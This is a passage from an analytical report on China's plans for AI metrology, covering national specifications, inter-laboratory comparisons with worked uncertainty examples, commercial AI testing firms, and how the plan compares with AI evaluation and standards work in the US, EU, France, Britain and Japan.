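The National Institute of Metrology would be the obvious choice to keep a top-level reference dataset, since it already keeps most of the national measurement standards. But its experience is mainly with physical quantities. At the Hefei exhibition in November, it showed a drone for calibrating other drones and a device that measures the flatness of silicon wafers with a resolution of 5 nanometres, according to The Beijing News. The institute would need radiologists and statisticians to certify a set of lung scans, and would probably have to borrow some from hospitals or the drug regulator's laboratories.

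Provincial institutes pass values down the chain and help write local specifications. Fujian's market regulator gives priority to projects that fill gaps in the national specifications, and such gaps should be easy to find in AI. Local laboratories also take part in *comparisons* (计量比对), in which several laboratories measure the same thing and check whether their results agree. Shanghai's market regulator lists AI among the fields it encourages in its 2026 call for comparison projects. The city pays for one class of comparison, on subjects such as trade and medical care, and Shanghai institutions that hold the relevant certificates must take part. In another class, open to any field, the lead laboratory must raise the money itself.

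For AI, the thing to measure could be a model whose files never change. Metrologists usually judge each laboratory by the ratio

*E* = (*x* − *x*<sub>ref</sub>) / √(*U*² + *U*<sub>ref</sub>²)

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *x*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference laboratory's, and the two *U*s are their 95% margins. A ratio between −1 and 1 counts as agreement. Suppose the reference laboratory scores the model at 85.0% ± 1.0 points, a second laboratory at 84.0% ± 1.5 and a third at 82.0% ± 1.5. The second laboratory's ratio is −1/1.8, or about −0.6, which is fine. The third laboratory's is −3/1.8, or about −1.7, so it has either made a mistake or understated its uncertainty. It might have used a different prompt or a stricter grader. The margins can leave out the choice of questions because all three laboratories use the same ones.

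Such a comparison needs no physical unit or new centre. It would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether Chinese laboratories can already measure a model consistently.

Committees of specialists draft the national specifications. On World Metrology Day in 2022, SAMR announced two such committees, one for AI metrology and one for digital metrology. According to SESEC, an aerospace metrology institute in Beijing runs the secretariat of the AI committee, and the National Institute of Metrology runs that of the digital committee. Both committees' tasks include setting up reference data and drafting specifications. MTC48, the committee for standard reference data that SAMR approved in June, could also do some of this work. A specification for certified chest scans could reasonably go to any of the three, and it isn't clear how they will divide such work.

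Committees in older fields are also interested in AI. The committee for surveying and mapping began its second term in April with a meeting of nearly 100 people in Guangzhou. The Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping reports that the committee sees its field moving from instruments towards intelligent systems, data quality and trustworthy algorithms. The secretariat's immediate tasks are to write a five-year plan and speed up the drafting of specifications.

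### The promised centres and pilots

The closest existing model for the promised AI centres is probably the national industrial metrology and testing centre (国家产业计量测试中心), which serves a particular industry. SAMR has approved the construction of 32 such centres. The Beijing News calls centres that cover smart speech "especially scarce" (尤为稀缺) and asks how many measurement problems the 32 have solved.

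An AI centre might, for example, test speech systems. The newspaper, which visited the speech technology company iFlytek, names three indicators that need common test specifications: how much speech a system recognises correctly, how reliably a device responds to its wake-up phrase in a noisy room, and how natural a synthetic voice sounds. A centre could measure the first two by counting errors on certified recordings, using a calibrated sound meter to set the background noise. Naturalness is harder to measure because it depends on listeners' judgments. A centre could fix the panel, the recordings and the rating scale, but the result would be a quantity defined by that procedure, like an octane number.

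SAMR has been more specific about other centres. It plans at least 30 national quality inspection centres and 300 public testing platforms for 2026–2030, according to *市场监管总局：我国将建设国家质检中心不少于30家* (Dai and Zhao, 2026). The short report doesn't mention AI metrology. Some of the new facilities may test AI products, but testing products is different from developing references.

The search found no call for applications for the AI centres. Six months is a short time to set up a research centre, but it is long enough to invite applications. SAMR and MIIT issued their action plan on industrial metrology in July 2025 and opened the first call for projects two months later.

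One of the two promised pilots, the one in smart supervision, may have begun under another name as the October pilots against rigged household meters and car chargers. However, The Beijing News discusses the October pilots alongside SAMR's general metrology priorities for the year. If SAMR does count them as the promised pilot, the plan's first result will be better policing of ordinary instruments rather than a measurement of AI.

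A healthcare pilot could start with the retinal photographs that the drug regulator's scientists have already labelled. SAMR would mainly have to choose a laboratory to certify the labels and hospitals to check whether the certified results predict performance on their own patients.

### The ten projects announced in November

In November SAMR and MIIT chose ten metrology projects from 116 applications. Their call covered ten fields, including AI, but that doesn't mean each field got a project. Chen identifies at least nine of the ten:

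| Project | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Wafer testing | Electrical tests on chips before they leave the silicon wafer |
| "Time grating" standard | Very precise measurement of angles |
| Quantum standard for microwaves | The strength of microwave electric fields |
| Hydrogen | Quality and carbon footprint at 50 or more production sites and filling stations |
| Low-altitude aircraft | Position and movement in flight |
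| Exosomes | Tiny particles released by cells, of interest in biomedicine |
| Electricity, computing and carbon | What computing consumes and emits |
| Rare-earth magnets | Manufacture and recycling |
| Drilling equipment | Screw threads on oil and gas equipment |

None of these projects measures an AI model. The project on electricity, computing and carbon comes closest, but it deals with the resources that computing uses, which don't show whether a model's answers are correct. An unidentified tenth project could still be about models, but that seems unlikely because SAMR and MIIT would have had good reason to mention it when they described the list.

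The selection criteria may explain why no reference for AI models is among the winners. SAMR and MIIT wanted projects that relieve "chokepoints" (卡脖子), where China depends on technology that other countries can withhold, or that fill gaps at home and abroad. Several winners address foreign embargoes. A reference for AI models would fit only the second criterion, and its applicants would have had to explain what they meant to measure.

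The wafer project had no such difficulty. ifeng Finance reports that it came first on the list and that the China Electronics Standardization Institute leads it. The team plans a calibration chain with four levels: a national standard, a portable calibration device, an adapter, and the probes that touch the wafer. The chain works like the greengrocer's, but for voltages and currents instead of weights. A team proposing such a chain for language models would first have to decide what to use as the top-level standard.

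The projects also shouldn't count as progress on the guidelines, because the November round would very probably have taken place without the guidelines. In its notice, MIIT says the projects implement the 2025–2030 action plan and doesn't mention the guidelines. NDRC co-signed the guidelines but is not one of the two bodies that chose the projects. An earlier round under the same plan opened eight months before the guidelines appeared, drew 124 applications and also produced ten projects.

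At least one device for measuring AI use is already running. China Southern Power Grid demonstrated a meter in Hefei that takes seconds to produce an "electricity, computing and carbon bill" for an exchange with a chatbot. The meter counts the tokens independently and checks the total against the supplier's records, so customers who pay by the token don't have to trust the model's reported count. The Beijing News reports that data centres in Guangzhou, Shantou and elsewhere have installed it.

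### Have any specifications for AI appeared?

Around the start of July, SAMR published 45 national metrological technical specifications. The Beijing News's *市场监管总局发布45项国家计量技术规范* (2026) lists the main fields as the environment, electromagnetism, clinical medicine, and physical and chemical analysis. It names four of the specifications, which cover carbon dioxide monitors, reference gases, automatic water samplers and ozone analysers. None of these four concerns AI, and the fields listed make it unlikely that any of the other 41 does.

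China Market Regulation News lists a better candidate from the first half of the year, a specification for testing the automated parking of connected cars (《智能网联汽车自动泊车性能计量测试规范》). Automated parking systems usually rely on AI to recognise the space and any obstacles. The obvious quantities to measure are the distance from the wheels to the painted lines, the angle of the parked car and the time taken. All three have units, and a laboratory can calibrate the instruments used to measure them.

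The laboratory can estimate how often the car fails to park by counting failures over repeated attempts. If the car succeeds in all of 100 independent attempts, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 3%. The laboratory would need new trials for rain, darkness or a different car park. Parking is a good early subject for AI metrology because anyone can see whether the car is in the space, while two people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is good.

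Drafting a specification usually takes a year or more, so the parking specification was probably well advanced before May, and the July batch is poor evidence that SAMR has neglected the guidelines. The guidelines should affect drafting plans first. SAMR started work on 401 new or revised specifications in the first half of 2026, on top of the 2,339 already in force, but it must have settled many of those topics before the guidelines appeared. The 2027 plan will be a fairer test. If it includes a specification on evaluating large models or calibrating smart sensors, two of the gaps that Wei and Zeng named, that would be a clear sign that work had begun.

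### Is there a market for AI testing?

Commercial firms are already offering AI testing without waiting for the references. GRG Metrology told investors in October that its AI testing business was still small but that each service had already produced client cases, according to the National Business Daily. A listed company has reason to play up its AI work, which makes its admission that the business is small more credible. There is some demand, but GRG gave no revenue figure to show how much.

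Tiansu Metrology, a smaller competitor, is at an earlier stage. It told investors in September that it could assess robot safety, run special AI security tests and look for software vulnerabilities, but was still developing the market, the same newspaper reports.

Some customers are probably paying for compliance rather than for measurement itself. GRG helps clients register their models, and Tiansu offers to help government departments run security testing platforms. A developer who needs a report for a regulator will tend to choose the cheapest laboratory whose report the regulator accepts, and has little reason to pay extra for a stated uncertainty or a traceable result unless the regulator asks for one.

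The Beijing News asks how willing companies are to pay for metrology, and how publicly funded institutes can avoid duplicating the work of commercial testers. The division of work could follow the market for scales, with public institutes keeping the reference datasets and checking the laboratories while companies do the routine tests. But Wei and Zeng expect metrology institutes to sell testing and evaluation too. An institute that did both would be checking the work of its own competitors, who might reasonably want someone else to run the comparisons.

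### AI as a measuring tool

Much of what Chinese officials and companies present as "AI + metrology" is AI that does measurement work, such as the Jiangsu robot that checks pressure gauges. A photograph from the same exhibition shows a humanoid robot testing thermometers that also measure humidity. The numbers on the certificates describe these instruments, not the robots.

Guangdong's state inspection group, a much larger organisation, opened a research station in June with Zhang Jingzhong, a mathematician known for his work on automated proof. The station is meant to bring AI into testing and certification, and the announcement does not mention testing AI itself. The group issues more than seven million test reports a year, according to the Yangcheng Evening News, so saving even a minute on each would free more than 100,000 hours of work.

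A similar case appears in SAMR's library of successful industrial metrology projects, to which it added 117 entries in November. One of the ten entries SAMR singled out combines a laser technique with AI to analyse bauxite, the ore of aluminium, on the production line. Chen also lists a method for calibrating industrial robots among the ten. That method measures a machine, but an industrial robot can repeat a fixed movement without AI, so the title alone doesn't show that the project measures AI.

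An institute does both kinds of work when it has to show that its own AI tool is reliable. Suppose the Jiangsu institute wants to know how often its robot accepts a faulty pressure gauge. Skilled staff could prepare 300 gauges with known faults and mix them with good ones. If the robot rejected all 300, the institute could say with 95% confidence that the robot misses fewer than about 1% of such faults. The institute would also have to count how many good gauges the robot rejected, since a robot that rejected everything would pass the first test. Metrologists already have the gauges, reference instruments and staff for this, so their own robots may be among the easiest AI systems for them to measure.

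## How does the plan compare with work abroad, and could it shape international rules?

Other governments already do much of what the guidelines call for, but they spread the work across separate bodies and programmes. American officials test advanced models, European committees write requirements to support a binding law, and France's metrology laboratory certifies how companies develop AI. China is unusual in trying to build all of this on its system of weights and measures. If the plan affects international rules, it will probably do so through written standards, because metrologists have no working system for comparing AI measurements across borders.

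### Who measures AI in other countries?

NIST is the closest foreign counterpart, since it is both America's national metrology institute and the home of the government's AI testing centre. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a new NIST programme will grade models on exclusive data. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). NIST has for years run this kind of test on face-recognition software, using photographs that the companies submitting the software never see.

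The testing centre focuses on the most capable models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Chris Fall, then the centre's director, called its work "measurement science" in MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

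In November the centre asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than without it. If 20% of volunteers complete a laboratory task unaided and 35% complete it with a model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The "SI" in the title stands for super intelligence, not the International System of Units.

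Private firms do some of the work. Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks, DualChem, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) criticizes safety claims for relying "entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. That overlooks the government's own tests, though the government needs a company's consent to test its unreleased models.

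The centre's independence is in doubt too. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reports that the centre's staff have been informally reporting to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, although the November draft came out two weeks later.

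Europe starts from the law. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a *harmonised standard*, a written standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The only such standard for AI so far is EN 18286, which became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers how a company organises and documents its work. It doesn't set a level of accuracy or provide a reference for calibrating tests, although CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote it, say in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything".

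The other standards are late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which is partly why the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards from the European AI committee and 35 in development. Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more open.

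The AI Act does give metrologists a role. Under Article 15, the Commission must work with bodies such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities" to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. Providers of high-risk systems must also declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. An agreed way of measuring accuracy would make the declared figures comparable, and SAMR wants to solve much the same problem.

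France's national metrology laboratory, LNE, has tested AI systems such as speech recognition and translation software since about 2008. Since 2021 it has also offered a voluntary certificate for the processes a company uses to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. The certificate is evidence of careful work, but it does not provide a measured value for any particular model. LNE also belongs to INESIA, the institute for AI evaluation and security that the French government set up in 2025.

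Britain divides the work between two organisations. The National Physical Laboratory keeps the national measurement standards and studies the uncertainty of machine-learning results. It founded the AI Standards Hub with the Alan Turing Institute and the British Standards Institution in 2022 to share knowledge about written standards. The AI Security Institute, part of a government ministry, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It gets early access to models through voluntary agreements and gives away its testing software, Inspect.

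Japan's AIST, a public research institute that includes the national metrology institute, has published guidelines on machine learning quality since 2020. They separate the qualities that users notice, such as safety and fairness, from properties of the data and model that developers can control. Companies can apply the guidelines themselves.

| Body or system | What it measures or checks | Legal effect | Who may test |
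|---|---|---|---|
| China's guidelines | Planned: models, data and computing | None by themselves | Not settled; probably institutes and commercial laboratories |
| NIST and CAISSI, US | Model performance; cyber, chemical and other risks | None by themselves | Government staff and partners, with the developer's consent before release |
| Standards for the EU AI Act | So far, company procedures | Presumption of conformity if harmonised | Usually the provider; an approved outside body for some products |
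| LNE, France | AI systems and development processes | Certificate is voluntary | LNE |
| National Physical Laboratory, UK | Research on uncertainty and trustworthiness | None | No official AI test |
| AI Security Institute, UK | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | None by themselves | Its staff and contractors |
| AIST, Japan | Quality of data and machine-learning systems | Guidelines are voluntary | Anyone who applies them |

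SAMR has a wider remit than most of these bodies, which would let it bring a new reference dataset into written standards, laboratory licensing and the approval of medical software. But it has less experience than the American and British institutes, at least with the most capable models, which they have tested since 2024.

### How does one country come to trust another's measurements?

A French laboratory can rely on a weight calibrated by China's National Institute of Metrology because of an arrangement that national institutes signed in 1999. Each institute compares its measurements with those of other institutes, lets foreign colleagues review its procedures, and lists what it can measure, and how precisely, in a public database run by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The other institutes then recognise its certificates for the listed measurements.

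These comparisons work much like those between Chinese laboratories, except that there is usually no reference laboratory to supply the right answer. The institutes instead calculate a reference value from their own results, giving more weight to the more certain ones:

*x*<sub>ref</sub> = Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub>/*U*<sub>i</sub>²) / Σ(1/*U*<sub>i</sub>²)

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is an institute's result and *U*<sub>i</sub> its 95% margin. Suppose three institutes did this with the same questions and an AI model whose files never change.

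| Institute | Score | Difference from the reference value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.6% ± 1.0 | −0.2 ± 0.7 |
| B | 85.4% ± 1.0 | +0.6 ± 0.7 |
| C | 83.0% ± 2.0 | −1.8 ± 1.9 |

The reference value is (84.6 + 85.4 + 83.0/4) / 2.25, or 84.8%. The margins in the last column are slightly smaller than the institutes' own because each result is also part of the reference value. All three institutes agree within their margins, C only barely. If C had claimed a margin of ± 1.0 instead of ± 2.0, it would have failed and had to find its mistake or admit to a larger uncertainty.

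All three could still be wrong, for instance if their shared answer key contained errors.

The BIPM's database is organised around fields such as length, mass, electricity and chemistry, so an AI score has no obvious place in it. Ordinary testing laboratories have a parallel arrangement, under which national accreditation bodies recognise one another's judgements of laboratories' competence. A Chinese laboratory accredited for an AI test could use that arrangement to make its reports more credible abroad, but a foreign regulator would still decide whether to accept them and could insist on a different test.

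Written standards are set internationally through a different process. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop most of their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, which had published 37 by August 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025). A country proposes a subject, experts from several countries draft the text, and national standards bodies cast one vote each. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

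These documents are voluntary, but under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A Chinese method is therefore more likely to enter foreign rules if China gets it into an ISO/IEC standard than if it appears only in a Chinese specification.

### Have institutes compared their AI measurements?

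A limited search found no comparison of AI scores under the BIPM arrangement, and none that included China's National Institute of Metrology. Government AI safety institutes have run the nearest equivalents. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and several languages. They reported that seemingly small differences in method could affect the results, as the studies of prompt wording suggest. Larger groups of institutes ran two more exercises in 2025, one in ten languages and one on AI agents.

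NIST also lists joint work by the British institute and its American counterpart. Through these exercises, the institutes learned about one another's methods but didn't produce an agreed reference value or a public list of who can measure what.

China was not among the founding members of the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Chinese metrologists could still organise a comparison through the BIPM or the Asia-Pacific metrology organisation, where they already work with American, British and Japanese colleagues on other quantities.

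### What do SAMR's two figures of 78 mean?

Reports of SAMR's press conference on AI standards on 24 November 2026 use the number 78 for two different things. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), Xinhua's English account in Global Times, gives it as the total of 29 general international standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular industries. The National Business Daily gives it as the number of Chinese *national* standards that SAMR wants translated into 12 languages. A report by the popular-science outlet Kepu China contains both figures, which confirms that they are separate counts that happen to be equal.

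| Figure | What SAMR counts | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 29 + 49 = 78 | International standards whose development China leads or coordinates | Some published, others still in progress |
| 78 | Chinese national standards for translation into 12 languages | Planned or under way |
| 15 | Chinese national standards with foreign-language versions | Published |

The total of 78 includes unfinished work, because the Chinese word 研制 means developing or drafting. Among Kepu China's examples, one part of a series on predicting when industrial equipment will need maintenance has been published, while a standard on using AI to run smart cities is only an approved project. SAMR also described a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which it developed with several other countries, as the first international standards proposal of its kind. Other countries can still change or reject a proposal.

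Officials also don't all count the same things. In August an official from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the number of "key standards" for AI at nearly 200, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). That figure probably covers mainly domestic standards, so subtracting one number from the other would be meaningless.

Even an accurate count would be a weak measure of influence. A country that leads many narrow standards few people use can have less influence than one that supplies a few key definitions everyone adopts. The leader of a project writes the first draft, which matters because people tend to edit a draft rather than start again, but experts from other countries can remove anything they dislike. Counting the laws, contracts and laboratories that use a standard would be more informative. SAMR didn't give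 those figures, although it did offer one example from Europe.

### Did the EU adopt a Chinese-led data standard?

At the press conference, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that "relevant EU bodies" (欧盟相关机构) had adopted a Chinese-led standard on AI data quality, ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024. He called it an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules. The National Business Daily's headline shortened this to adoption by the EU. Two days later, Yicai reported a more careful version from the National Data Administration, which referred to "relevant European bodies" and more than 30 European countries.

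The European edition of the standard supports the second version. According to its foreword, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), CEN approved the text without modification on 18 May 2025. The national standards bodies of 34 countries, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, which are not in the EU, had to adopt it by November 2025 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. CEN is an association of standards bodies, not an EU institution, so it is accurate to say that Europe's standards bodies adopted the standard, but not that the EU did.

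According to the foreword, a joint ISO/IEC committee prepared the text. The foreword doesn't name a lead country, which is normal for an international standard and is not evidence for or against China's claim to have led the work.

Adoption was also fairly routine. On the same day, CEN approved a companion document on measures of data quality, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Canada also adopted the Chinese-led part that year, as CSA's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025). European bodies prefer to adopt international standards where they can. By June 2025, 12 of the European AI committee's 15 published standards came from ISO and IEC, according to the World Internet Conference.

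The larger exaggeration is about compliance with the AI Act. In October 2026 the only harmonised standard for the Act was EN 18286, so a company that follows ISO/IEC 5259-4 gains no legal presumption that its data meet the Act's requirements, though doing so may help it prepare its documents.

European experts are writing their own standard for that purpose. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes a draft, prEN 18284, with measures of whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* outlines what seems to be the same draft, with sections on retiring old datasets and keeping test data independent. A Chinese reference dataset would also face both problems.

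The Chinese-led standard sets out how an organisation should plan, evaluate and improve the quality of its data, including how to manage labelling, but it doesn't define particular tools. Two hospitals could both follow it and still produce labels with very different error rates. The standard does contribute to international rules, but because it is a process standard and not a measurement standard, its adoption shows little about whether other countries would accept a measurement standard from China.

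The episode suggests that Europeans may be less willing to accept a document others wrote the more legal weight it carries. They readily import general standards, but they wrote their own quality management standard for the AI Act even though an international one, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed.

### Would the plan reduce China's reliance on foreign benchmarks?

*China Unveils National Roadmap to Strengthen AI Metrology Capabilities*, in Metrology News, cites unnamed analysts who suggest that domestic evaluation methods could make China less dependent on foreign benchmarks and give it more say in how the world governs AI.

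Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published their scores on American tests, including MMLU and HumanEval. This dependence is mild because nobody can take back a benchmark that anyone can download, whereas a foreign supplier can stop selling chip-testing equipment. China also has plenty of its own tests. C-Eval, which researchers mainly from Shanghai and Tsinghua released in 2023, has nearly 14,000 questions in Chinese on 52 subjects. China mainly lacks tests with certified answers and stated uncertainties, which other countries mostly lack too.

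The argument is stronger for tests that their owners keep private, since NIST, for example, could refuse to let a Chinese company use its exclusive data. It is also stronger when a rival government publishes the results. In September 2025 the American centre reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. NIST also lists more recent work by the centre on two models from Z.AI, another Chinese developer. Whatever the merits of these evaluations, Chinese officials have an obvious reason to want their own figures, just as American buyers would have reason to be wary of a SAMR report on OpenAI.

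Domestic references would be most useful where local conditions matter. For example, retinal photographs from Chinese hospitals are a better guide to a program's performance there than a foreign set, because they reflect local cameras and patients. Domestic references would probably have less effect on general models, since Chinese developers with customers abroad will keep publishing scores on the tests those customers know.

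People abroad can adopt a reference without signing anything, if it is good enough. In the 1990s researchers turned two of NIST's collections of handwritten digits into MNIST, a free, simple and convenient dataset that became one of the most widely used tests in machine learning without any agreement between governments. Later researchers did find about 15 wrong labels among its 10,000 test images. A Chinese dataset could spread in the same way, but an institute that keeps its scans secret to protect the test would make this much harder.

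### Common measures or rival systems?

A shared reference would save a great deal of work. Suppose five countries each want 1,000 lung scans, each labelled by three specialists. If every country builds its own set, the specialists make 15,000 readings. If they all use the same set, 3,000 are enough, and a developer can take one test instead of five. Each country would still need some local scans to check that the results hold for its own patients and equipment. SAMR similarly expects translating its standards to reduce certification costs for Chinese companies that export computing equipment and models.

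The fear is that China and Western countries will build separate, internally consistent systems. A model might then have one score in Beijing and another in Brussels, with no way to convert between them. Scores from different test procedures can be converted only if both tests measure the same quantity, and Chinese and Western definitions of "harmfulness" differ.

Governments can limit the damage without agreeing on everything. Singapore and the United States have mapped Singapore's AI Verify testing framework onto NIST's guidance for managing AI risks, so companies can see which parts of one satisfy the other. In a study led by a Chinese research institute with a European partner, the World Internet Conference expects agreement to come faster on technical performance than on safety and governance. By that reasoning, it would make sense to start with computing efficiency and diagnostic accuracy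 and leave "trustworthiness" until near the end.

China may find partners sooner in Southeast Asia than in Europe. The 15 translated standards include versions in Khmer and Lao, and China has started joint projects on AI standards with Cambodia and Laos, according to the technology news site TMTPost. The World Internet Conference notes that developing countries often adopt others' mature standards because they lack the resources to write their own. A health ministry that buys Chinese diagnostic software might well accept the Chinese test that comes with it. The ministry would then depend on a foreign reference itself, unless it could inspect the data and check the labels.

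A Chinese institute and a Western one could run a modest test of whether the systems can connect by measuring the same AI model. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so both institutes could download identical files. They could start with arithmetic questions, where neither side disputes the answers, and publish both scores with their uncertainties. Metrologists have kept making such comparisons of mass and length through many political disputes, but the weights they compare have never been a matter of national security in the way that advanced AI models now are.
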